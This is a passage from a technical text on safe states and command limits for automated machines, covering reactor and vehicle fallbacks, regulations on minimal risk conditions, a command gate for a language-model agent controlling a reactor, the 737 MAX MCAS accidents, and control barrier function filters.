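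Engineers also have to work out how long such a state stays safe. If full cooling lowers a reactor's temperature from its normal 150 °C by 0.05 °C per second and the contents solidify at 60 °C, someone has to reduce the cooling within half an hour.

A full shutdown of the site can be worse than a partial one. Suppose six vessels each release 30 tonnes of gas an hour when they shut down, and their shared flare can burn 100 tonnes an hour. Any three can shut down together safely, but all six would send the flare 180 tonnes an hour. The operator could stagger the releases, or isolate some vessels and keep them cool. A shutdown also leads to a restart, when temperatures and flows pass through ranges that are rare in normal operation.

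Another common response to a lost signal is to hold the last value, which leaves each valve where it was. This avoids a sudden disturbance, but the last value was right only for the moment when the controller chose it. Suppose an AI controller's computer crashes while it is refilling a tank. Water keeps flowing in at 12 m³ an hour and out at 10 m³ an hour, so a tank with 4 m³ of free space overflows after two hours. Holding is acceptable if the plant settles at a safe level with its inputs fixed, or if a timer ends the hold early enough. In this example, the timer might close the inlet after 30 minutes.

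If an AI controller only adjusts setpoints, losing it does not have to shut anything down. The conventional controllers can return gradually to setpoints that engineers have approved, such as 150 °C for the reactor. The plant then runs less efficiently but keeps producing, and the trip remains available if the temperature actually rises. Returning to approved setpoints is usually the best fallback for an AI that supervises a process, as long as they suit the plant's current operation. Setpoints for normal running may be dangerous halfway through a start-up.

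### The minimal risk condition

In automated vehicles, the safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE's document defining the levels of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself but relies on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as one that reduces crash risk when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) points out that this definition contains no acceptance criteria for any particular situation. The consortium sorts the possible outcomes into parking outside the traffic lane and stopping in the vehicle's path. Parking requires steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect other road users. Stopping in the vehicle's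 path may be the only option after a broken axle, a flood or a serious conflict between sensors.

Even a car that can still drive may fail to reach the roadside. In the consortium's example, the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic, and the reserve runs out before the car can cross the other lanes. An emergency stop from 120 km/h at 4 m/s² takes only 8.3 s and 139 m, but crossing a queue can take minutes, so a battery sized for the stop may be far too small to get the car to the shoulder. The consortium asks manufacturers to keep enough power for a controlled stop at all times, and to hold the car stationary afterwards without using power. It also asks standards bodies to decide when a car should stop where it is instead of trying to park.

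The Stanford Center for Internet and Society has published the criticism that, if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the driving system can reach in the circumstances, every system that can stop achieves it. A car that always stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond would then count as level 4, although it has long been the standard example of level 3.

The proposed remedy defines two conditions. The attainable condition is the best state the driving system can reach with its present faults. The expected condition is the state a working driving system would reach in the same vehicle and surroundings. This state is outside the traffic lane unless the vehicle or the road prevents it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in lane meets both definitions. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find the shoulder, a stop in lane meets only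 the attainable condition, and the driving system has failed.

This is an improvement because a manufacturer can no longer lower the standard by leaving out a spare sensor or battery. But the proposal requires someone to decide where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins, which is difficult for a part such as a brake actuator. The Stanford article acknowledges this problem but argues that J3016 already makes a similar distinction elsewhere.

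Other standards bodies have mostly described types of stop. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder and gives general rules for choosing between them, but it does not cover how a car detects that it needs to stop.

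### European and UN rules

EU law describes how a vehicle should reach a safe state in more detail than the state itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. To reach this state, the vehicle should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder after a severe failure. It must also warn its passengers and other road users.

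The vehicle may leave the stop only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. The one exception is that an operator, on board or remote, may request that the stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever functions still work. The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added detailed rules for automated parking but did not change the definition. Under the new rules, a parking system goes directly to the minimal risk condition when it detects damage or misuse, but not when a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area.

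The UN's vehicle forum adopted its global rules for automated driving as UN Regulation No. 185 at its 22–26 June 2026 session, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They also need an audited safety management system, a way to record data and a programme for monitoring vehicles in use. In a report summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafters relied more on these measures than on fixed tests with pass marks.

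The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to be at a standstill with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space. These range from minimal action to nearly completing the trip, and the summary does not rank them by preference.

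SAE noted in *ADS* (2026), a proposal it made in April before the vote, that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. A vehicle that stops in one has still reached its mitigated risk condition, so the manufacturer need not report a failure to reach it. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE also rejected a lower standard for vehicles without a standby driver. It argued that vehicles with and without one must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules.

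Experts then removed an explanation of how the two kinds might differ, because they had not fully explored the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In September 2026, three months after the vote, the UK submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on still-open questions about the definition of the regulation's central safety term and about how to assess the risk of a stop.

American regulators and manufacturers also asked for firmer criteria in their comments on the parallel UN rules for countries such as the United States. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and vehicles, wanted testable requirements for reaching a minimal risk condition. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) wanted objective measures in general. It also objected to a draft requirement that a vehicle stay in place after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it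 to move, because help may be far away in parts of the United States.

### A tunnel, a level crossing and a fire engine

A tunnel is the first of three places where these definitions leave the choice of safe state open. Suppose a car's main computer fails at 80 km/h in a tunnel with no shoulder, 900 m from the exit. Braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop in lane within 62 m. This satisfies J3016 and also meets the expected condition in the Stanford proposal, since the road offers nowhere else to stop. However, drivers behind may not see the car in time, and a fire after a collision would fill the tunnel with smoke. If the backup controller can still steer and detect obstacles, driving out at 30 km/h takes 108 s and is probably safer. The EU wording favours driving out because it specifies the safest possible place, but it applies only if the backup was built to run that long.

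Stopping in lane on a level crossing is the worst failure of the fourth test, because a train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop. The car has to clear the tracks even if a fault has just occurred. Moving a 5 m car across a 12 m crossing takes about 2 s at 30 km/h, so steering and propulsion have to be fail-operational for at least that long. At the 6 km/h allowed by the EU exception, this takes 10 s, and the operator must first notice the problem. The better protection is again an action limit that lets the car enter the crossing only when the whole car will fit on the far side. If the driveshaft breaks on the tracks, no safe state is left, and the priority is to get the passengers out and warn the railway. A stop there might still meet the expected condition, because the vehicle rather than the driving system has failed.

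Suppose the car has stopped in a narrow street and a fire engine needs to pass. The car is stable and may well have reduced the risk of a crash. The J3016 and EU definitions mention only these two conditions and leave out the people waiting for the fire engine. The EU rule against leaving the stop before the fault has gone could even keep the car in the way, unless an operator uses the 6 km/h exception. Manufacturers should therefore give emergency crews a direct way to move a stopped vehicle without relying on the network.

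A rule that vehicles should always clear the road would also be dangerous. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Moving to a better place is safe only if the car can detect what is around and beneath it. A sensible approach is to choose a stopping place before any fault occurs, update it along the route, mark the places where the car must not stop, and move again after a collision only when someone has checked that the way is clear.

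The table applies the four tests to the machines discussed here.

| Machine | Hazard | Safe state | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Hits a person or a rack | Stopped with spring brakes on, clear of fire exits | Brake springs and linings, enough clear floor |
| Robot arm with a load | Drops the load or traps someone | Stopped with joints braked and gripper closed | Joint brakes, spring or stored vacuum, manual release |
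| Humanoid robot | Falls on someone | Sitting or kneeling, then power off | Leg motors, balance sensor and battery for a few seconds, clear space around it |
| Heated reactor | Runaway reaction | Feed and heating off, cooling and stirring on | Valve springs, cooling water, backup power for the stirrer |
| Storage tank | Overflows | Inlet closed | Valve spring, working timer or level sensor |
| Car on a motorway | Collides after a fault | Parked outside the traffic lane, or stopped in lane if it cannot get there | Steering, brakes, sensors and backup power until it has stopped |
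| Car at a level crossing | Hit by a train | Stopped before or beyond the tracks | Clear space on the far side, a few seconds of steering and propulsion |

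## Fixed limits on commands

A fixed limit, such as the warehouse robot's top speed of 2 m/s, applies the same bound to every command, whatever the machine is doing. Engineers usually start with fixed limits because they are easy to build and verify. Comparing a command with a constant takes a few lines of code, and a tester can cover every case that matters.

### Kinds of limit and where to enforce them

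| Limit | Example | Where to enforce it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp on magnitude | The robot's speed stays between 0 and 2 m/s | Motor drive | Full speed toward a wall |
| Limit on rate of change | The robot speeds up by at most 1 m/s² | Motor drive | A slow, steady change to a harmful value |
| Setpoint range | The reactor's temperature setpoint stays between 140 and 160 °C | Conventional temperature controller | Overshoot, and bad combinations of acceptable setpoints |
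| List of permitted functions | A language-model agent may call `set_temperature` but not `disable_alarm` | Gate between the agent and the plant | A permitted function at the wrong moment |
| Limit on total change | The setpoint moves at most 4 °C further from normal in any hour | Gate that keeps a history | Harm that needs only a small change |
| Expiry time | A speed command lapses after 0.15 s | Motor drive | A faulty program that keeps renewing a bad command |

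The best place for a limit is usually the last device before the actuator, because any program between an earlier check and the actuator can undo that check. For example, a gate may stop the AI controller from opening the heating valve beyond 80%, while a maintenance program writes to the valve directly. A limit in the valve's electronics covers both programs. A narrower heating pipe is better still, because software can't change its width. However, the last device often has little information. A motor drive can check a speed against a 2 m/s limit, but it has no record of the past hour's commands. Most machines therefore need limits in more than one place.

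Rate limits should usually restrict speeding up more than slowing down. If engineers also applied the 1 m/s² limit to braking, the robot would need 2 m instead of 1 m to brake from top speed, and the stopping distances calculated earlier would be too short.

A clamp can also fail on a value that is "not a number" (NaN), which a program may produce by dividing zero by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the rule "if the speed is above 2, set it to 2" lets it through. A check that the value is a finite number therefore has to come before the clamp.

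Expiry times limit how long a machine follows its last command if the AI controller stops sending new ones. Suppose the controller sends a robot 20 speed commands a second, and the controller's computer crashes while the robot is at top speed. Without an expiry time, the drives keep following the last command. If each command lapses after 0.15 s, the robot travels at most 0.3 m before it begins to stop. When a command lapses, the robot stops and the reactor returns to an approved setpoint.

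Lists of permitted functions matter most for language-model agents, which can write a command nobody expected. The list should also cover each function's arguments, including the vessel, the unit and the number. One function that is too general makes the list ineffective. For example, an agent that may call `write_register(address, value)` can change anything the plant's computer can change.

### A gate for the heated reactor

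The gate below sits between a language-model agent and the reactor's conventional temperature controller. Every five minutes the gate sends the agent a numbered snapshot of the plant, and the agent has to quote that number in its reply.

```
when a command c arrives:
    if c does not parse:                                      reject
    if c.function is not on the permitted list:               reject
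    if c.function is "shut_down":                             shut down, then end
    if c.snapshot is unknown, already used or over 60 s old:  reject
    if c.vessel or c.unit is wrong for c.function:            reject
    if c.value is not a finite number from 135 to 165:        reject

    v = clip(c.value, 140, 160)                    # setpoint range
    v = clip(v, setpoint - 1, setpoint + 1)        # change per command
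    away = max(0, |v - 150| - |setpoint - 150|)    # movement away from normal
    if away + (sum of away over the last hour) > 4:           reject

    setpoint = v
    expires = now + 15 minutes
    mark c.snapshot as used and record away
    send v to the temperature controller and report v to the agent

every second, whether or not a command arrives:
    if now > expires: move setpoint toward 150 at 1 degree per minute
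```

The snapshot number lets the gate measure a command's age with its own clock, so a wrong clock on the agent's computer doesn't affect the measurement. The number also lets the gate block a second copy of an old command. A request to shut down the reactor skips the age check, because it is worth obeying even if it arrives late.

The hourly limit slows a series of small changes. With only the limit of 1 °C per command, ten commands could raise the setpoint from 150 to 160 °C in 45 minutes. The hourly limit stretches this to just over two hours, which gives operators more time to notice. Movement back toward 150 °C does not count, because otherwise the gate would block a correction once the agent had used up its allowance. The hour also has to be a rolling one. If the allowance reset at the top of each hour, the agent could move the setpoint by 8 °C in 35 minutes, with 4 °C before the reset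 and 4 °C after it.

The expiry check needs its own timer because the rest of the program runs only when the agent sends a command, and a crashed agent sends none. A rejected command leaves the previous setpoint in force, but only until it expires. If the gate rejects every command for 15 minutes, the reactor starts to return to 150 °C.

### Clipping or rejecting

Clipping replaces a command that is too large with the nearest permitted value, while rejecting discards the command. Clipping suits small excesses, such as a command of 2.1 m/s from the warehouse robot's controller, because the machine keeps working and the result is close to the original command.

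A large excess is more likely to be a mistake, and clipping it can produce a plausible but harmful command. Suppose the correct setpoint is 150 °C but the agent sends it in Fahrenheit, as 302. Clipping alone would turn this into 160 °C, the highest allowed setpoint. The gate above clips values up to 5 °C outside the range and rejects anything further out.

Clipping can also change a robot's path when a command has several parts. A robot that drives at speed *v* and turns at *ω* radians per second follows a circle of radius *v*/*ω*. If its controller requests 3 m/s and 1 radian per second, the requested curve has a radius of 3 m. Clipping only the speed to 2 m/s tightens the radius to 2 m, and the robot may cut the corner and hit a rack. Reducing both the speed and the turn rate by a third keeps the robot on the requested path.

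Rejecting a command is risky because the machine continues with its previous one. If a garbled message contained an instruction to slow down, the robot keeps its old speed until a valid command arrives or the previous command expires. Rejection is therefore safe only if commands expire quickly.

### When permitted commands add up

Boeing's MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, had a limit on each activation but not on the combined effect of repeated activations. It was automatic but used no machine learning. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail.

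Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6° of stabilizer movement, out of a physical maximum of 4.2° nose-down, and later raised the limit to 2.5° at low speeds. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could move the stabilizer again five seconds later, starting from wherever the pilot had left it. At the normal rate of about 0.27° per second, two activations without correction could reach the physical maximum in little more than 20 seconds.

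On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one, and MCAS used only the left. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots, all within about seven minutes. The captain's corrections mostly offset the commands. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections were too short, and the stabilizer moved gradually toward its nose-down end. The force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, although the regulations allow at most 75.

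Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development. KNKT found that they judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one. The limit on each activation was therefore sufficient only if pilots reliably cancelled that activation's effect. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew stopped the movement by switching off the stabilizer's electric motor, but they took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find that solution.

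Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that false readings from a single sensor caused four nose-down movements that the crew had not commanded. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, disputed the Ethiopian account of why the sensor failed and thought a bird had probably struck it, but agreed that the false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

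The review by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), describes three changes to MCAS that bear on this problem:

- MCAS can activate only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value.
- MCAS stops moving the stabilizer at a position that leaves the pilots enough control through the column alone.
- MCAS ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5°.

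The position limit is probably the strongest protection against accumulation, because it holds however many commands came before. The limit of one activation depends on the software correctly recognizing when one event ends and another begins, and faulty readings that jump between high and low could cause errors. A limit on total movement in one direction would have been worse than a position limit, because it would have counted movement that the pilots had already reversed and could have disabled MCAS when the aircraft needed it. Where a machine can measure the quantity that causes harm, such as the stabilizer's position, engineers should limit that quantity directly.

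### An allowed speed into a wall

The warehouse robot can cause harm even if none of its commands is unusual. Suppose it is 10 m from a wall at top speed, and its AI controller has mistaken the wall for an open doorway. Over the next 5 s, the controller sends 100 commands to drive at 2 m/s. Each command is below the speed clamp, leaves the speed unchanged, uses a permitted function and arrives on time, but the robot still hits the wall at full speed.

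Recognizing the mistake late helps only a little. If the controller orders a stop 1 m from the wall, the robot travels 0.5 m before the brakes engage and has only 0.5 m left to slow down, so it still hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

Engineers could lower the clamp to 0.2 m/s so that a collision does little damage, but the robot would then take 50 s instead of 5 s to cover the same 10 m. A fixed clamp has to be low enough for the most dangerous place the robot can reach, so it slows the robot everywhere else. The speed cap calculated earlier from the free distance avoids this slowdown because it falls only as the robot gets closer to the wall.

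### What clipping does to a learned policy

Clipping can make a learned policy behave worse, even though each clipped command is safer than the original. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy learned, in a simulator without a speed clamp, to drive at 3 m/s for 2 s and then turn into an aisle 6 m away. On the real robot, the clamp reduces the speed to 2 m/s. The policy still turns after 2 s, as if the robot had driven at 3 m/s, but the robot has covered only 4 m and turns into a rack.

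Frequent position measurements reduce this error but do not remove it, because the policy still chooses actions suited to a faster machine. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, demonstrated the problem on a small drone. Their safety filter was more elaborate than a clamp because it simulated several steps ahead, but like a clamp it changed commands before they reached the motors. A policy trained without the filter followed its intended path poorly once they added the filter, while one trained with it flew more smoothly and followed the path better. They also describe chattering, in which the controller repeatedly drives the machine towards a limit and the filter repeatedly drives it back, making the machine jerk back and forth.

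Limits on commands can cause controllers that keep learning in service to adapt incorrectly. If a limit reduces an adaptive controller's command and the aircraft turns less sharply than predicted, the controller may adjust itself as though the aircraft had become less responsive. *Software Enabled Control* describes an older remedy called pseudo-control hedging, which adjusts the target sent to the controller to allow for the part of the command that the limit removed, so that the limit creates no error for the controller to learn from.

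The natural solution is to include the limits in training, but the designer must then choose which command the training program learns from. Suppose the policy proposes 3 m/s and the clamp reduces this to 2 m/s. Many training programs contain a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed 2 m/s, because otherwise the critic would attribute the results of driving at 2 m/s to the 3 m/s command. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that some training methods, called on-policy, have to store the command the policy chose. These methods treat the clamp as part of the robot, so that a 3 m/s command makes the robot drive at 2 m/s.

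This second approach can stop the policy from learning. Commands of 2.5, 3 and 5 m/s all have the same result, so the training program has no reason to prefer one over another. Researchers call this action aliasing. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it can halt training completely if it affects much of the range of possible commands early on. The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared difference:

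adjusted reward = reward − *α*(proposed command − executed command)²

With *α* = 1, a proposal of 3 m/s loses 1 point and a proposal of 2.5 m/s loses 0.25, so training again rewards a lower command. The weight *α* needs tuning. If it is too small, the policy may keep proposing speeds above the clamp's limit, and if it is too large, the policy may drive more slowly than necessary.

Clipping can also hide a difference between training and service. Many policies add random variation to their commands during training but not in service. Suppose a policy's average command is 2.6 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and commands are clipped at 2 m/s. In training, about 12% of its commands fall below the limit, so the robot sometimes drives more slowly than 2 m/s. In service, the policy always outputs 2.6 m/s, so the robot always drives at 2 m/s.

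Training with limits need not make the final policy less capable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can still reach the best performance possible within the safety constraints if training and operation use the same filter. The proof concerns what training can achieve in principle, so a penalty may still help in practice. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats a shared filter as critical, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

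However, the policy may come to depend on the limits. If a robot trained with a 2 m/s clamp and no penalty routinely requests 5 m/s, nobody will notice until the clamp fails. A penalty reduces this danger, but engineers should still check what the policy requests as well as what the robot does. Changing a limit after training brings back the original mismatch, even if the new limit is stricter. If a warehouse expects to change the clamp daily, training should vary it too, and the policy should receive the current limit and the last executed command as inputs.

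### Limits in industrial practice

Google's data centres were an early large-scale case of a neural network controlling industrial equipment within fixed limits. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. The operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. By 2018 a new version controlled the cooling directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

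Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded any action it had low confidence in, checked the rest against limits the operators had set, and sent the best one to the data centre. The local control system then checked that action against its own limits. Operators could return to conventional control at any time, and the system switched to a neutral state automatically if it broke a safety limit. Both changes were gradual to avoid a sudden disturbance.

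The second check protects against errors in the cloud software and in transmission. It does not help if both sets of limits omit the same hazard, which is likely if the same people wrote them.

Google deliberately kept the limits narrow at first, accepting smaller energy savings. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These figures come from the developers and measure energy, so they are weak evidence of how well the limits worked. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local system rejected a command. They quote an operator who was surprised that the AI had learned to reduce the energy needed for cooling in winter by making colder water than usual. A setpoint range based only on past practice would have prevented this. Engineers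 who want such improvements should base the range on what the equipment can safely tolerate and widen it in steps.

Data-centre cooling also tolerates errors fairly well, because a building full of cold water warms slowly. A system that acts every five minutes has time for checks that would be too slow for a robot.

Government guidance is more cautious about direct control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with Australian and other partners, covers critical infrastructure such as dams and water treatment works. It advises operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It also advises them to define safe operating bounds and set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI. The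 guidance favours network designs that send data out of the plant without giving outside systems permanent access to it. A cloud controller like Google's needs a route back in, so a gate on that route should accept only a short list of permitted commands.

CISA gives no numerical limits, which would be difficult to set in guidance that covers so many kinds of plant. Its advice on human involvement can also overload operators. A controller that acts every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and an operator who almost always agrees will probably stop reading the requests carefully. Two nested ranges would reduce the load. In the heated reactor, the gate could accept setpoints from 148 to 152 °C automatically, refer anything else between 140 and 160 °C to an operator, and reject the rest. If the operator does not answer before the request expires, the setpoint should stay where it is.

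## Limits that change with the state of the machine

The speed cap based on free distance is a simple state-dependent limit. The robot recalculates it on every pass of the control loop, because a speed that is safe far from a wall is dangerous close to it. Safety filters extend the idea to commands with several parts and to machines that move in more complicated ways.

### Safe sets

A filter has to account for future states, because a machine can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car 2 feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is within the limits at that moment, from the safe set, which contains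 only states from which the machine can stay within them.

The property that makes a set safe in this sense is controlled invariance. A set *S* is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed command always keeps the machine inside. Let *x* be the state, *U* the set of commands that the actuators can carry out, and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state that follows when the machine carries out command *u* in state *x*. Then *S* is controlled invariant if

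for every *x* in *S* there is a *u* in *U* such that *f*(*x*, *u*) is also in *S*.

Since the next state is also in *S*, the same holds at the next step and every step after that. Engineers look for the largest such set inside the constraint set, because a smaller one restricts the machine more than necessary. Mathematicians call this largest set the viability kernel.

The warehouse robot's state consists of its distance *d* to a fixed obstacle and its speed *v*. Its constraint set contains every state with *d* of at least 0.2 m, the margin used earlier. If we ignore the delay for now, the robot needs *v*²/(2*b*) to brake, so its safe set contains every state in which *h* is zero or more, where

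*h* = *d* − 0.2 − *v*²/(2*b*).

*h* is the distance that would be left beyond the margin if the robot braked fully from now on. Under full braking *h* stays constant, because every centimetre the robot moves forward also shortens its remaining braking distance by a centimetre. Full braking therefore always keeps the robot in the set. No larger set would work, since the robot may not be able to brake harder than *b*.

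### Control barrier functions

The simplest filter would let the AI controller do anything until *h* reached zero and then brake fully. The robot would lurch, and any small error at the edge would put it outside the safe set. A control barrier function filter intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The engineer chooses the constant *α*. *h* may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as *h* does. With *α* = 1 per second, at least 37% of the starting value of *h* is left after one second and 14% after two, and *h* never becomes negative.

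Earlier barrier methods did not let *h* fall at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticizes that rule as too restrictive in the interior of the safe set. For example, the warehouse robot's *h* falls unless it brakes fully, so the older rule would make it brake fully as soon as it started to move, even in an empty hall.

To get a limit on the robot's acceleration *a*, note that *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and that *v* changes at the rate *a*. This gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *a* gives

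*a* ≤ −*b* + *αbh*/*v*.

Suppose the robot is 1.6 m from a wall at 2 m/s, with *b* = 2 m/s² and *α* = 1 per second. Then *h* = 1.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.4 m, and the acceleration must be at most −2 + 0.4 = −1.6 m/s². If the AI controller misclassifies the wall as a doorway and requests +0.5 m/s², the filter replaces the request with the nearest permitted value, −1.6 m/s², and the robot slows down.

When a command has several parts, such as speed and steering, the filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimization problem on every cycle:

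minimize ‖*u* − *u*requested‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

For most motorized machines, d*h*/d*t* depends linearly on the command, so the problem is a quadratic program, which ordinary computers can solve in about a millisecond. If the robot can steer, the nearest permitted command may be a slight turn instead of hard braking.

The value of *α* sets how early the filter acts. When the robot is moving at top speed, the filter starts slowing it 3.2 m from the wall with *α* = 1 per second and 1.6 m from the wall with *α* = 5 per second. The later start saves time but leaves less room for errors.

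### Adding the delay

The calculation above leaves out the 0.25 s delay before the brakes take hold, during which the robot travels another 0.5 m. It is then 1.1 m from the wall, still at 2 m/s, so *h* is 1.1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.1 m. The filter has acted too late, and even if the robot brakes fully from that point, it stops 0.1 m from the wall and uses up half of the margin meant for scanner error.

Engineers can fix this by calculating *h* for the moment when the new command will take effect. The filter uses the commands it has already sent to predict the robot's position and speed 0.25 s ahead. At top speed, this moves the edge of the safe set from 1.2 m to 1.7 m from the wall, which matches the distance from the hazard analysis. With *α* = 1 per second, the robot starts slowing down at 3.7 m instead of 3.2 m. Like the hazard analysis, the prediction has to use the longest possible delay.

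If the obstacle is a person, *h* also has to subtract the distance that the person can walk while the robot stops.

### When the model is wrong

The proof that the robot stays in its safe set holds only if the robot can brake as hard as the proof assumes. Suppose a wet floor halves the maximum braking to 1 m/s². When the robot is 1.6 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, the filter still calculates *h* = 0.4 m, but the true value is −0.6 m. Even with immediate full braking, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

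A robust filter uses the worst plausible value everywhere. If it always uses a braking deceleration of 1 m/s², the wet floor is no longer a problem, but the robot is also slower on dry floors. At 1.7 m from a rack, it is limited to 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

Smaller errors are less serious. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a machine subject to disturbances stays within a somewhat larger set than the original one. This helps only if the actuators have some strength in reserve. When *h* is negative, the formula for the warehouse robot requires deceleration greater than *b*, which is impossible if *b* is already the limit of its brakes. A designer could define *h* with *b* = 1.6 m/s² for brakes capable of 2 m/s², and accept the longer distances.

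Another approach sets limits using the uncertainty of a learned model of the machine. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem trained neural networks to predict an aircraft's motion and calculated the uncertainty of each prediction. This uncertainty rises sharply outside the conditions the networks were trained on. When it exceeds about ten times its level in the training data, the protection steers the aircraft back toward those conditions. Designers no longer have to set each limit by hand, which is slow and expensive for unusual aircraft.

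The method's drawback is that it detects unfamiliar conditions rather than dangerous ones. It would keep an aircraft out of a harmless manoeuvre that nobody had recorded. It could also miss a hazard that the model's inputs do not show, such as a wet floor that a warehouse robot detects only when it brakes. Antonakis and Kraïem acknowledge that the lack of theoretical guarantees currently keeps protection based on reinforcement learning out of industrial use in aerospace.

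### When no command is permitted

A filter may have to enforce rules that conflict. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a tall load that tips if the robot brakes harder than 1 m/s². At 1.6 m from the wall, the barrier condition requires braking of at least 1.6 m/s², so no command satisfies both rules and the optimization has no solution.

Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter break a rule in exchange for a penalty. The load rule becomes "brake at no more than 1 + *s*", and the optimization adds a large multiple of *s*² to the quantity it minimizes. The filter then brakes at 1.6 m/s² with *s* = 0.6, and the load may fall. If both rules had slack and were penalized equally, the filter would brake at about 1.3 m/s² and break both, so the robot might drop its load and still hit the wall. Slack therefore belongs only in rules whose violation the operator can tolerate, and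 the safety proof no longer covers those rules.

A better solution for the tall load is to set *b* = 1 m/s² in *h* whenever the robot carries one. The robot then keeps enough distance to obey both rules. *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) proves that one filter can keep a machine inside several safe sets at once, even if its commands change abruptly. This result requires the optimization to have a solution, so designers should check in advance that it has one in every state the machine can reach.

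### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The robot's *h* came from a short formula for braking distance. Nobody has such a formula for an aircraft close to stalling or an arm with seven joints. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set numerically instead.

The calculation starts from the present margin *ℓ*(*x*), which for the robot is *d* − 0.2. It then looks for the value *V*(*x*), the smallest margin the machine will ever have from state *x* if it always acts as safely as possible. This value satisfies

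*V*(*x*) = min{*ℓ*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}.

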